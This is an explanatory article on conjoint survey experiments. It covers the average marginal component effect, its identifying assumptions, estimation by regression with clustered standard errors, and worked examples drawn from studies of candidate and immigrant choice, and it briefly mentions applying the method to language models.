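# Conjoint experiments and their use in evaluating AI systems

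## What a conjoint experiment is and which problem it solves

In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge options with several features that all vary at random at once. A respondent might see two presidential candidates, each with an age, a religion, a profession and a few other traits, and pick one. Because the traits are assigned at random, many respondents' choices across many pairs show how much each trait raises or lowers a candidate's chance of being chosen. Market researchers have used versions of the method since the 1970s to learn which product features buyers care about, and political scientists adopted it later. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto worked out what the method can establish about cause and effect. Since about 2024, researchers have given the same kind of task to language models, the AI systems that produce text in reply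 to a written prompt.

### Bundled treatments

In an ordinary survey experiment, the researcher randomly splits respondents into groups, gives each group a different version of some text, and compares their answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference between the versions must be the cause. But the versions usually differ in more than one way, and the researcher can't tell from the comparison which differences mattered.

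Brader, Valentino and Suhay, in *What Triggers Public Opposition to Immigration?* (2008), gave white, non-Latino Americans a mock *New York Times* report on immigration. Some versions stressed the drawbacks of immigration and others the benefits. Each version also featured a photograph of a recent immigrant, either Jose Sanchez from Mexico or Nikolai Vandinsky from Russia. The report on drawbacks raised opposition to immigration more than twice as much when it featured Sanchez than when it featured Vandinsky, although the evidence for that difference was borderline (a p-value of about 0.07).

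It is unclear what the respondents were reacting to, because the name, the face and the country all changed together. Each also suggests things the article never mentioned, such as the man's schooling or religion. Brader and colleagues had eight judges rate 40 photographs, then picked one clearly Latino face and one clearly European face that scored about the same for wealth, attractiveness, friendliness and respect for the law. A graphic artist put the two heads on the same body. The researchers chose Russia partly because Russians, like Mexicans, mostly arrive speaking another language. Such matching removes some rival explanations, but it doesn't separate the effects of the name, the face and the country.

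This design is reasonable for testing whether it matters which group the news shows readers, as Brader and colleagues wanted to do, since real newspapers also print the name, the face and the country together. It is of little use for finding out whether Americans object to Mexican origin itself or to the low level of education they associate with it. Hainmueller and colleagues, who use this experiment as their example, call the components of such a treatment "aliased". A larger sample would not help, because no respondent saw the components separately.

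One solution is to vary a single attribute. In *Attitudes toward Highly Skilled and Low-skilled Immigration*, Hainmueller and Hiscox (2010) asked whether the United States should admit more immigrants, using two versions of the question that differed only in whether they described the immigrants as low-skilled or high-skilled. Any difference in the answers then comes from that wording. But each experiment measures the effect of only one attribute, and even a short survey is expensive to field. People may also respond differently when a question focuses their attention on skill than when skill is one fact among many, as in a real application file.

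### Varying every attribute independently

A conjoint experiment shows respondents many facts about each option but varies each fact independently of the others. Suppose respondents choosing between immigrants care only about education, not country of origin. They choose immigrants with a college degree 60 percent of the time and immigrants without one 40 percent of the time. If the researcher gives every Russian a degree and no Mexican one, respondents will choose Russians 60 percent of the time and Mexicans 40 percent, and the 20-point gap will look like a preference for Russians. If the researcher instead tosses a coin for each immigrant to decide whether they have a degree, about half of each nationality will have one. Respondents will then choose both nationalities 50 percent of the time, and the 20-point gap will appear between immigrants with a degree and those without.

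The reasoning is the same with eight or nine features as with two. If the researcher draws each one independently, the Mexican immigrants in the experiment will on average resemble the Russian ones in every other listed feature, so simply comparing the two groups isolates the effect of country of origin.

In life, education, occupation and country of origin are correlated, and a researcher who reproduced those correlations for realism would again have trouble separating their effects. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore keep unusual combinations, such as a French immigrant who once entered the United States without authorisation. Such people are rare but can exist, and a respondent can form a view of them.

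### Profiles, attributes and tasks in two experiments

Hainmueller and colleagues demonstrated the design with two experiments, which also illustrate the standard vocabulary. In the first, in July 2012, 311 Americans compared hypothetical presidential candidates. The respondents came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each candidate is a *profile*, one of the options that a respondent judges. An *attribute* is a feature that the researcher varies, and its *levels* are the values it can take. This experiment had eight attributes.

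| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Religion | Catholic, Evangelical Protestant, Mainline Protestant, Mormon, Jewish, none |
| College education | none, state university, community college, Baptist college, Ivy League college, small college |
| Profession | lawyer, high school teacher, business owner, farmer, doctor, car dealer |
| Annual income | $32,000, $54,000, $65,000, $92,000, $210,000, $5.1 million |
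| Race or ethnicity | Hispanic, White, Caucasian, Black, Asian American, Native American |
| Age | 36, 45, 52, 60, 68, 75 |
| Military service | served, did not serve |
| Gender | male, female |

"White" and "Caucasian" are separate levels because the researchers wanted to see whether the two words would draw different responses. A level is strictly a piece of wording, so two wordings for the same fact can be two levels.

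Six attributes with six levels each and two with two levels each allow 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 profiles. A computer drew every level independently, with equal probabilities, and showed two profiles side by side. One such screen is a *task*, and each respondent had six. The order of the attributes also varied randomly between respondents, so that no attribute would benefit from always being at the top. It stayed the same across each respondent's six tasks to make them easier to read.

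In each task, respondents first made a *forced choice*, in which they had to pick exactly one of the two candidates. They then gave each candidate a *rating* from one ("never support") to seven ("always support"). Respondents can rate both candidates high or both low, but in the forced choice they have to give up one candidate's advantages to get the other's.

The respondents completed 1,733 tasks and so judged 3,466 profiles, fewer than 2 percent of those possible. Few profiles will have come up even twice, so researchers cannot compare one complete candidate with another. But each of the six professions appeared on about 580 profiles, enough to compare car dealers with business owners. Researchers therefore usually estimate an average for each attribute, called the average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the average change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when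 one attribute moves from one level to another.

The second experiment, reported in full in Hainmueller and Hopkins's *The Hidden American Immigration Consensus* (2015), put respondents in the position of immigration officials. Between December 2011 and January 2012, 1,407 US citizens from a nationally representative panel each looked at five pairs of applicants and chose the one they "would personally prefer to see admitted to the United States". They also rated each applicant from one to seven. The researchers had interviewed the same people about their attitudes, including ethnocentrism (the tendency to think better of one's own group than of others), at least three weeks earlier so that those questions would not influence the choices.

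The applicants varied in nine attributes: gender, education, country of origin, command of English, profession, job experience, employment plans, reason for applying and prior trips to the United States. Some levels were worded as observations about the applicant. For command of English, the best level was that the applicant spoke fluent English during the admission interview, and the worst was that the applicant spoke through an interpreter.

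Many Americans would like fewer immigrants of every kind, and on a rating scale they could give every applicant a low score. The forced choice made them admit one of two applicants, so their answers showed whom they preferred, regardless of how many immigrants they wanted overall. Hainmueller and Hopkins wanted to separate these two questions because they thought earlier research had conflated them.

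The immigrant experiment also did not draw all attributes independently. Applicants could be escaping persecution only if they came from Iraq, Sudan or Somalia, and they could be doctors, research scientists, computer programmers or financial analysts only if they had at least two years of college. These two restrictions reduced the number of possible profiles from 1,478,400 to 897,920. The researchers excluded the other combinations because they saw no sensible answer to questions such as how people would treat a research scientist who had never been to school. The experiment therefore cannot measure an attribute's effect across the excluded combinations; for example, it cannot show how having no schooling would affect a scientist's chances.

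The design also does not separate an attribute's effect from the effects of things the profile omits. Hainmueller and Hopkins left out religion because they chose attributes to approximate what an immigration official would know. A respondent who reads that an applicant comes from Iraq may still assume a religion, and any effect of that assumption on the answer will count as an effect of the country. Adding attributes reduces this aliasing, but longer profiles require more attention, and some respondents may stop reading after the first few rows.

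### Potential outcomes

The claim that these experiments measure causes rests on the idea of potential outcomes, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. For every pair of candidates that the screen could display in a task, there is an answer that a given respondent would give. All these answers, whether or not she actually gives them, are the potential outcomes. Suppose she chooses a rich veteran with a college degree over a poor graduate who never served. Replacing the opponent with a veteran without a degree has an effect on her choice only if she would then choose the opponent. An effect is thus a difference between two potential outcomes, but the researcher normally sees only one of them, because the respondent faced only one of the two pairs. Researchers get around this by randomly assigning pairs to many respondents. The people who see the first pair then do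 not differ systematically from those who see the second, so the average answer in one group can stand in for what the other group would have answered.

### Where the method comes from

The word "conjoint" comes from mathematical psychology. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory of conjoint measurement, which the economist Gérard Debreu had reached independently in 1960. They wanted to know whether things like tastes can be measured at all, since preferences can't be added the way lengths can, by laying two rods end to end. Luce and Tukey proved that preferences can still be placed on numerical scales if a person's ranking of combinations of attributes is consistent in certain ways. One condition is that someone who prefers level *a* of an attribute to level *b* when a second attribute is fixed at one level must also prefer *a* to *b* when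 the second attribute is fixed at any other level. The theory concerns order and quantity and doesn't involve random assignment.

Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the idea into marketing in 1971. Green (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that they had been mapping how consumers perceive products and were excited by a technique that could complement the maps with measurements of preference. Early studies typically listed four or five attributes of a product on each card and had people rank or rate the cards. By the time Green was writing, companies and consultants had applied the technique hundreds of times.

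Sociologists separately developed a very similar tool, the factorial survey. Guillermina Jasso and Peter Rossi used it in 1977 to study which earnings people consider just, and others applied it to criminal punishment, sexual harassment and child abuse. It appealed to researchers on such subjects partly because no single attribute stands out as the point of the question. A respondent who rates a candidate lower for being Black can cite the candidate's age or profession instead, and so has less reason to hide the preference. Hainmueller and colleagues describe this as a potential advantage of conjoint experiments too.

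In 2014, Hainmueller and colleagues changed how researchers pick the profiles and analyse the answers. The usual advice had been to use a small, systematically selected set of profiles, and most analysts then fitted a statistical model of how people decide. A common choice is the conditional logit, which gives each attribute a utility weight and assumes a particular form of random error. Such a model uses the data efficiently if people decide in roughly the way it assumes, but otherwise its results are not valid. Hainmueller and colleagues instead draw profiles at random from the whole set and make no assumption about how people decide. Their method estimates the average effect of each attribute without bias whether respondents weigh up all the attributes, go by the most important one and look at the next only to break a tie, or settle for whatever seems good enough. This requires a few conditions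 that the design guarantees or that researchers can partly test with the data. However, the estimates do not show how respondents arrived at their choices.

The design suits AI models because researchers write the text a model receives and can vary every attribute in it freely. It also works without a theory of how the respondent decides, which is useful when there is no reliable theory for the model being studied.

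## What the average marginal component effect is and what identifies it

### Comparing whole profiles

The most basic causal question about a conjoint task is whether a respondent would answer differently if the screen showed different profiles. For one respondent, that effect is the difference between two potential outcomes. Most experiments report its average over a population, the average treatment effect (ATE):

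ATE(s₁, s₀) = E[Yᵢ(s₁) − Yᵢ(s₀)]

Here s₁ and s₀ are two complete screens of profiles, Yᵢ(s) is the answer respondent i would give to screen s, and E is the average over the population. In an ordinary survey experiment, the estimate is the difference between two groups' average answers. A conjoint experiment usually has no such groups, because hardly anyone saw either screen.

Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, asked 503 Americans to choose between hypothetical Democrats who might run against Donald Trump in 2020. Each respondent completed 15 tasks, and each task showed two candidates described by ten attributes, for a total of 7,545 tasks and 15,090 profiles. They report 233,280 possible profiles, although the levels they list multiply to 362,880. Either count gives more than 50 billion possible two-profile screens, of which the experiment could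 show at most 7,545.

The other difficulty, which more data would not solve, is that the answer is useful to few people. Bansak and colleagues imagine comparing a 61-year-old straight white woman, a former business executive who has never held office, with a 37-year-old gay Latino man who went from the law into a state legislature. If respondents preferred one of them, the reason could be age, gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity, occupation or political experience. This is the same problem of bundled treatments that conjoint experiments were supposed to solve. The comparison is worth making if the two screens represent real alternatives, such as two match-ups that might occur in a coming election, but researchers mostly want to know about one attribute at a time.

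### The definition

Whether voters prefer a rich candidate to a poor one may depend on the candidate's other attributes and on the opponent. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that voters may expect different economic policies from a rich conservative and a rich liberal, so wealth may help one more than the other. Income can therefore have a different effect for each combination of the candidate's other attributes and the opponent's attributes. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is a weighted average of these effects.

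In principle one could calculate it as follows. Take a candidate with a particular age, religion, profession and so on, and a particular opponent. Find the share of people who would choose this candidate if she were rich and the share who would choose her if she were poor but otherwise identical, and subtract. Do the same for every other combination of candidate and opponent. Then average the differences, weighting each combination by its probability. As a formula:

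AMCE(t₁, t₀) = Σ E[Yᵢ(t₁, a, b) − Yᵢ(t₀, a, b)] × p(a, b), summed over all a and b

The symbols t₁ and t₀ are two levels of the attribute, here rich and poor. The letter a stands for all the other attributes of the same profile, and b for the attributes of the competing profile. Yᵢ(t₁, a, b) equals 1 if respondent i would choose the profile and 0 if she would choose its competitor. The weight p(a, b) is the probability of that combination of attributes under the profile distribution, so a different distribution can give a different AMCE.

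The sum therefore averages over the profile's other attributes and over the competing profile, while E averages over respondents. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) constructs the same quantity by starting with the effect of an attribute on one person's choice with everything else fixed, then averaging over profiles for that person, and then averaging over people.

The AMCE averages over competing profiles, including their incomes, so a rich candidate will sometimes face another rich candidate. The AMCE of income therefore compares how a rich candidate and a poor one would each do against a randomly drawn opponent. Applied researchers have sometimes confused this with the rate at which rich candidates beat poor ones.

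An AMCE is also relative to the baseline level, t₀. In the 2020 experiment, describing a candidate as straight rather than gay raised the probability that respondents chose the candidate by about 4 percentage points. With gay as t₁ and straight as t₀, the AMCE would be about minus 4 points.

The formula also applies to non-human respondents and to experiments other than conjoints. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) applies it unchanged to language models prompted to answer as particular survey participants. The study of immigration news described earlier varied both the immigrant and the tone of the report. Anyone who compares the two immigrants while pooling the two tones is estimating an AMCE, usually without calling it that.

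The formula gives each combination of a and b the same weight at t₁ as at t₀, so the comparison holds everything else equal, even when the attributes are correlated in the real world. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt 2026) argues that holding everything else equal is a choice about which effect to study, and that credible causal inference doesn't require it. In its running example, a prosecutor reads arrest files. A researcher could compare how the prosecutor treats a Black and a white arrestee who both came to police attention in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Or the researcher could let place vary with race, and compare a Black arrestee in Brownsville with a white one on the wealthy Upper East Side.

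Both comparisons are about what causes the prosecutor to act, and researchers can estimate either from the same random assignment, but the results can differ. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found that Hispanic voters had no detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate when everything else was equal, but did prefer one when the traits associated with ethnicity varied along with it. So an AMCE of zero for ethnicity would not show that people treat typical members of two groups alike.

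### A worked example with two posts

The whole calculation can be done by hand for a small example. A respondent sees two social media posts and must flag one. Each post either contains a slur or doesn't, and either has negative replies or doesn't. A computer sets each of these four features by a separate coin toss. If only one post contains a slur, the respondent flags that one. Otherwise, if only one has negative replies, she flags that one. If the posts match on both features, she tosses a coin.

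Each post can be one of four kinds, so there are sixteen possible pairs. The table gives the probability that she flags the post in the row when it appears with the post in the column.

| | Slur and negative replies | Slur only | Negative replies only | Neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur and negative replies | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Slur only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Negative replies only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
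| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The last column averages over the competing post, whose four kinds are equally likely. An attribute's AMCE also averages over the post's other attribute, which for the slur is the replies. A slur raises the probability of a flag from 0.375 to 0.875 among posts with negative replies, and from 0.125 to 0.625 among posts without them. Both differences are 0.50, so the AMCE of a slur is 0.50.

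Negative replies raise the probability from 0.625 to 0.875 for posts with a slur and from 0.125 to 0.375 for posts without one, so their AMCE is 0.25.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) gives the general definition in these two stages. The first stage averages over respondents and competing profiles to get one number for each profile, like those in the last column. The second stage averages the differences between these numbers over the profile's other attributes.

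The slur's AMCE is only 0.50, even though this respondent never flags a clean post over one with a slur, because half the competing posts also contain a slur. Adding a slur raises the chance of a flag from an average of 0.5 to 1 against a clean competitor, and from 0 to an average of 0.5 against a competitor with a slur. No respondent could produce a larger effect in this design. Ganter proves in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* that when all levels of an attribute are equally likely, its AMCE cannot exceed 1 − 1/D, where D is the number of levels. That maximum is 0.50 for an attribute with two levels and about 0.83 for one with six, such as religion in the 2012 candidate experiment. An effect of 0.40 is therefore close to the maximum for a two-level attribute but less than half the maximum for a six-level one.

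The 0.25 for negative replies is an average of two different effects. When the posts are tied on slurs, which happens in half the pairs, negative replies raise the probability of a flag by 0.5. In the other half they have no effect. Under this respondent's rule, nothing in the replies can outweigh a slur, so the effects of 0.50 and 0.25 don't mean that two complaints about a post count for as much as one slur.

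### Three assumptions

The notation Yᵢ(t₁, a, b) leaves out when the respondent saw the pair and which profile was on the left. This omission is justified only under two assumptions about how respondents behave. The third assumption concerns how the researcher draws the profiles.

*Stability and no carryover effects.* Let T and U be two complete sequences of profiles that respondent i might see during the experiment, and let Tₖ and Uₘ be the profiles in task k of the first and task m of the second. Let Yᵢⱼₖ(T) be 1 if she chooses the profile in position j of task k, and 0 otherwise. The assumption is that

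Yᵢⱼₖ(T) = Yᵢⱼₘ(U) whenever Tₖ = Uₘ

The assumption of stability and no carryover means that a respondent would give the same answer to the same pair of profiles regardless of which task it appears in and which other profiles they see before or after. A respondent who grows tired and starts reading only the first row violates stability. Carryover occurs when a respondent sees an outstanding candidate and then judges the next pair against that standard.

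This assumption lets researchers pool all tasks, as if each came from a new respondent with the same preferences. Recruiting people is usually the expensive part of a survey, so pooling provides much more data at little extra cost. A researcher who doubts the assumption can give each respondent one task, or analyse only the first. In the 2020 experiment, that would have left 503 of the 7,545 tasks.

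How strong the assumption has to be depends on what respondents do between tasks. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) considers giving the same people two kinds of task in close succession to separate an attribute's direct effect from its effect through something else. This requires a strong version of the assumption, because the first kind of task must not change how people approach the second. Interviewing them again weeks later would make that more plausible but would cost more.

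*No profile-order effects.* Let Yᵢᴸ(x, z) be 1 if the respondent picks the left-hand profile when x is on the left and z on the right, and let Yᵢᴿ(x, z) be 1 if she picks the right-hand one. The assumption is that

Yᵢᴸ(x, z) = Yᵢᴿ(z, x)

A respondent who prefers x when it is on the left also prefers it when the two profiles switch sides. The respondent in the worked example satisfies this condition, but she would violate it if she broke ties by flagging the post on the left instead of tossing a coin.

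Under this assumption, researchers can pool the left-hand and right-hand profiles and ignore position. Each task then provides two observations of whether a profile with given attributes is chosen, but they are not independent because choosing one profile means rejecting the other.

Taken literally, both assumptions require the same answer each time the same pair is shown, which a coin toss can't guarantee. But the AMCE is an average of probabilities, so only the probability of each answer needs to stay the same. The table can therefore enter 0.5 for a tie.

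*Randomisation of the profiles.* Let Tᵢⱼₖₗ be the level that the computer draws for attribute l of profile j in task k. The assumption has two parts:

Yᵢ(t) is statistically independent of Tᵢⱼₖₗ, and 0 < p(t) < 1 for every possible set of profiles t

The first part means that how respondents would judge any given profile is unrelated to which profiles they are shown. For example, people who dislike Mormon candidates are no more likely than others to be shown one. The second part means that the computer could draw any combination of attributes for which the researcher wants to define an effect.

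The probabilities can be unequal as long as each is positive. Bansak and colleagues made their candidates four times as likely to be straight as gay, and four times as likely to have no military service as to have served in any one branch, so that the profiles would roughly resemble the politicians expected to run.

Randomisation allows researchers to read a difference between averages as a causal effect, and it is the only one of the three assumptions that the design guarantees. However, it does not guarantee that every sample will be balanced. In a small experiment, the posts with slurs may by chance also have more negative replies than the others.

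The other two assumptions concern respondents and can be false however carefully the researcher draws the profiles, but data can provide evidence against them. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022), for example, turns each into a hypothesis that a statistical test can reject. Hainmueller and colleagues also mention an assumption implicit in the notation, that the order of the attributes within a profile makes no difference. Researchers can check this by varying the order between respondents.

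### From potential outcomes to observed choices

The definition of the AMCE includes choices that nobody will ever make. For each pair of profiles, it compares the share of the whole population that would choose a profile with level t₁ to the share that would choose the same profile with level t₀ instead. Identifying the AMCE means showing that it equals a quantity we could calculate from enough observed choices. The argument has two steps.

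The first step concerns one combination of a and b at a time. Consider the tasks in which a profile with level t₁ and other attributes a competed with b. The answer a respondent gave in such a task is her potential outcome for that pair, and the first two assumptions make it irrelevant in which task or on which side the profile appeared. Because the computer chose at random who would see the pair, the average answer of those who saw it equals, apart from sampling error, the average that the whole population would have given:

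E[Yᵢ(t₁, a, b)] = E[Y | t₁, a, b]

The left side is an average of potential outcomes over everyone. The right side is an average of observed choices, where the vertical bar means "among the tasks with". The same holds for t₀. Putting both into the definition gives

AMCE(t₁, t₀) = Σ {E[Y | t₁, a, b] − E[Y | t₀, a, b]} × p(a, b)

No potential outcomes remain. The averages come from the data, and the researcher knows the weights p(a, b) from having programmed the draw.

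This version would still be useless in practice if one had to fill in every term, since most combinations of a and b never occur in the data. The second step removes the need. When the computer draws the attribute independently of everything else on the screen, each combination of a and b is as common among profiles at t₁ as among profiles at t₀, and its frequency in both groups is p(a, b). Averaging the separate averages with those weights then gives the plain average over all profiles at that level:

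Σ E[Y | t₁, a, b] × p(a, b) = E[Y | t₁]

The AMCE is thus the difference between two overall shares:

AMCE(t₁, t₀) = E[Y | t₁] − E[Y | t₀]

In the example with the posts, if a researcher gave the respondent many such pairs, the respondent would flag 75 percent of the posts with slurs and 25 percent of the posts without. The difference is 0.50, as before, and the researcher doesn't need to sort the posts by their replies or their competitors to calculate it.

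A few hundred respondents can be enough for an experiment with hundreds of thousands of possible profiles. Bansak and colleagues explain that, when analysing a single attribute, the other attributes are like any other differences between respondents and tasks. They vary from one observation to the next, and randomisation balances them between the groups being compared. The argument holds even if attributes change each other's effects.

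### Forbidden combinations

The second step fails if some combinations can't occur. For example, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded doctors who hadn't been to college from the immigrant experiment. They call such a combination an "empty counterfactual", and Yᵢ is undefined for it.

An effect is a difference between two potential outcomes, and both must exist. The sum in the definition therefore includes only the combinations of a and b that are possible at both t₁ and t₀, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. For the effect of having a college degree instead of no schooling, this leaves out doctors, because the design does not allow a doctor with no schooling. For the effect of being a doctor instead of a janitor, it leaves out everyone with less than two years of college, including janitors with that little schooling. These two AMCEs come from the same experiment but describe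 different sets of applicants. The restriction does not apply to the competing profile, which the computer draws separately, so that profile can still be a doctor.

Simply comparing shares would now give the wrong result. Suppose applicants either have a degree or don't, and are gardeners, nurses or doctors, and that only people with degrees can be doctors. The five permitted kinds of applicant are equally common, and respondents choose them at these invented rates:

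| | Gardener | Nurse | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 0.30 | 0.40 | not allowed |
| Degree | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

On average, respondents choose applicants with degrees 60 percent of the time and applicants without them 35 percent of the time, a difference of 0.25. But part of this difference arises because respondents favor doctors, all of whom have degrees. A degree raises the probability of being chosen by 0.10 for gardeners and 0.20 for nurses, so the AMCE is 0.15. The researcher has to compare applicants with and without degrees within each profession and then average the differences, leaving out doctors because none lack a degree.

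Researchers can draw conclusions about the excluded combinations only by making a further assumption, such as that schooling has the same effect in every profession. It is therefore important to distinguish combinations that make no sense from those that are merely rare. Leavitt makes this distinction for race, noting that an arrest file that pairs one racial category with a neighbourhood and criminal record typical of another is unusual but well defined.

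Bansak and colleagues make a similar point using Barack Obama as an example. In 2006, a profile of the next American president with a white mother from Kansas, a black father from Kenya and a childhood spent partly in Indonesia might have looked like a randomisation error. In their own experiment, they didn't restrict how candidates' attributes could be combined, because they had chosen levels that could all plausibly occur together. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest giving odd but possible combinations a small probability instead of excluding them, which keeps every comparison available.

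## How the effects are estimated from choices

### From answers to an estimate

To estimate an AMCE, researchers usually arrange the data with one row per profile. The table below shows four tasks completed by the imaginary respondent who flags the post that contains a slur or, if both or neither do, the one with negative replies. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Task | Post | Slur | Negative replies | Flagged |
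|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

She flagged three of the four posts with a slur and one of the four without. The difference in means, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, estimates the slur's AMCE and here equals the true value. For negative replies, the same subtraction also gives 0.50, twice the true AMCE of 0.25. This estimate is too high because, by chance, every task paired a post that had negative replies with one that didn't, which normally happens in only half of tasks.

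A linear regression gives the same numbers:

flagged = α + β × slur + error

The best-fitting α is 0.25, the share of posts without a slur that she flagged, and β is 0.50, how much higher that share was for posts with a slur. If an attribute has more than two levels, the regression includes an indicator variable for every level except the baseline. Each indicator is 1 if the profile has that level and 0 otherwise. For age in the 2012 candidate experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues used five indicators and took 36 as the baseline, so each coefficient compares one age with 36. Researchers can put all the attributes into a single regression, which would have 32 indicators for that experiment.

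Molitor and colleagues prove that this regression doesn't require respondents to add up the attributes. When the computer draws the attributes independently, the indicators for one attribute are uncorrelated with those for the others, so the regression splits into a separate problem for each attribute. The indicators for a single attribute can reproduce the average outcome at each of its levels exactly. In a large enough sample, the coefficients therefore equal the AMCEs, even if the attributes interact in complicated ways.

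If the design excludes some combinations, the simple regression no longer works. In the earlier example of gardeners, nurses and doctors, where every doctor had a degree, regressing choices on the degree alone would give 0.25 instead of the correct 0.15. The regression has to include both linked attributes and their product:

chosen = α + β₁ × degree + β₂ × nurse + β₃ × doctor + β₄ × (degree × nurse) + error

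The effect of a degree is β₁ = 0.10 for gardeners and β₁ + β₄ = 0.20 for nurses. Weighting these two professions equally, and leaving out doctors as before, gives an average effect of β₁ + ½β₄ = 0.15. In the immigrant experiment, education and profession need this kind of averaging, and so do country of origin and reason for applying. For the other five attributes, the plain difference in means is enough.

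### Standard errors

A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the experiment. The estimate plus or minus two standard errors is roughly a 95 percent confidence interval. The usual formulas for standard errors treat the rows as independent. But the two rows of a task always have opposite outcomes, and someone who favours educated immigrants in one task will probably favour them in the next.

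Hainmueller and colleagues therefore cluster the standard errors by respondent. The software adds up each respondent's contributions to the estimation error and measures how much these totals vary between respondents. The estimated variances of the coefficients are on the diagonal of

V = G/(G − 1) × A⁻¹ (Σ sᵢsᵢ′) A⁻¹

where G is the number of respondents. The vector sᵢ sums, over respondent i's rows, the explanatory variables multiplied by the regression's error in that row, and A sums the products of the explanatory variables over all rows. The formula allows any pattern of dependence within a respondent but needs many respondents. Several hundred are enough, and with fewer one can instead resample whole respondents repeatedly and see how much the estimate changes.

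Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, object to having a row for each profile, because a choice between two profiles is one piece of information and the second row only repeats it in reverse. They prefer one row per task, which also makes it easier to study features of the pair, such as whether an incumbent faces a newcomer. They accept that clustering fixes the statistical problem, so their objection doesn't undermine published estimates. Clustering is still needed with one row per task, because one person's answers to different tasks may resemble each other.

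### What the 2014 paper found

The table shows effects on the ratings of presidential candidates, which Hainmueller and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Level | Baseline | Effect on rating | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy League university | no bachelor's degree | +0.13 | 0.02 |
| Served in the military | did not serve | +0.03 | 0.01 |
| Income of $5.1 million | $32,000 | −0.031 | 0.015 |
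| Evangelical Protestant | no religion | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Mormon | no religion | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Age 75 | age 36 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Car dealer | business owner | −0.08 | 0.02 |

A candidate's gender made no difference to respondents' choices, and race made very little. Hainmueller and colleagues say respondents penalised the oldest candidates slightly more than Mormon candidates, but the gap of 0.01 is too small to distinguish from chance.

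The forced choices gave similar results to the ratings. Being Mormon instead of having no religion lowered a candidate's probability of being chosen by 0.14 (standard error 0.03). The main difference was that the richest candidates got slightly lower ratings than the poorest but were chosen about as often. Respondents gave their ratings on the same screen, just after choosing, so the two measures might have differed more if separate groups had done the choosing and the rating.

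In the immigrant experiment, which used 14,018 profiles, a college degree raised the probability of admission by 0.18 (standard error 0.02) compared with no formal education, among immigrants outside the high-skilled professions. Speaking through an interpreter instead of in fluent English lowered the probability by 0.16. Having no plans to work lowered it more than any other single level. Country of origin mattered less than earlier research had suggested, and only immigrants from Iraq, Somalia and Sudan were detectably less likely to be admitted than those from India, the baseline.

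### Marginal means and interactions

A marginal mean is the share of profiles with a given level that respondents choose, averaged over everything else. In the earlier notation it is E[Y | t₁], so an AMCE is the difference between two marginal means. For the imaginary respondent, the true marginal means are 0.75 for posts with a slur and 0.25 for posts without one, and 0.625 for posts with negative replies and 0.375 for posts without them. In a forced choice between two profiles, respondents choose exactly half of all profiles, so a marginal mean above 0.5 means that they choose profiles with that level more often than average.

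Marginal means can also clear up an ambiguity in AMCEs. If every religion has a negative AMCE relative to having none, respondents may dislike religion in general or may particularly like candidates without one. Marginal means show how often respondents chose candidates of each religion and candidates with none. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019) point out in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* that most published studies use AMCEs to describe how much respondents favour something. They recommend marginal means for this purpose, especially when comparing groups of respondents.

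Clayton and colleagues also define a marginal mean for a particular match-up. When a post with a slur is paired with a post without one, our respondent's marginal mean is 1 instead of 0.75.

An interaction effect measures how much the effect of one attribute depends on another. For two levels t₁ and t₀ of one attribute and two levels m₁ and m₀ of another, it is

{E[Y | t₁, m₁] − E[Y | t₀, m₁]} − {E[Y | t₁, m₀] − E[Y | t₀, m₀]}

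Among immigrants with no plans to work, Hainmueller and colleagues found that respondents were 22 percentage points more likely to admit a doctor than a janitor. Among those who already had a contract with an employer, the difference was only 7 points and not statistically significant. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that respondents may use the profession to judge whether someone without work will need public support. Each effect has a standard error of 6 points. If the estimates are roughly independent, the interaction, which is the 15-point difference between the two effects, has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so the evidence that the effects differ is fairly weak.

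An interaction can be zero even when respondents don't add up the attributes. Our respondent considers replies only when the posts match on slurs, yet the interaction between slurs and replies is zero.

### Conditional logit

AMCEs don't show how likely one particular profile is to beat another, or how much of one attribute would compensate for another. A conditional logit can answer both questions if its assumptions hold. In this model, each profile has a utility V, the sum of its attributes multiplied by their weights, plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution called the extreme value distribution. The probability of choosing profile A over profile B is then

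Pr(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

Suppose travellers choose between hotels, and the model gives breakfast a weight of 0.5 and each extra dollar a weight of −0.02. Breakfast is then worth 0.5 / 0.02 = $25. If a hotel with breakfast costs $30 more than an otherwise identical hotel without it, its utility is lower by 0.1, and the model predicts that travellers will choose it about 48 percent of the time, even if the data don't include that exact pair.

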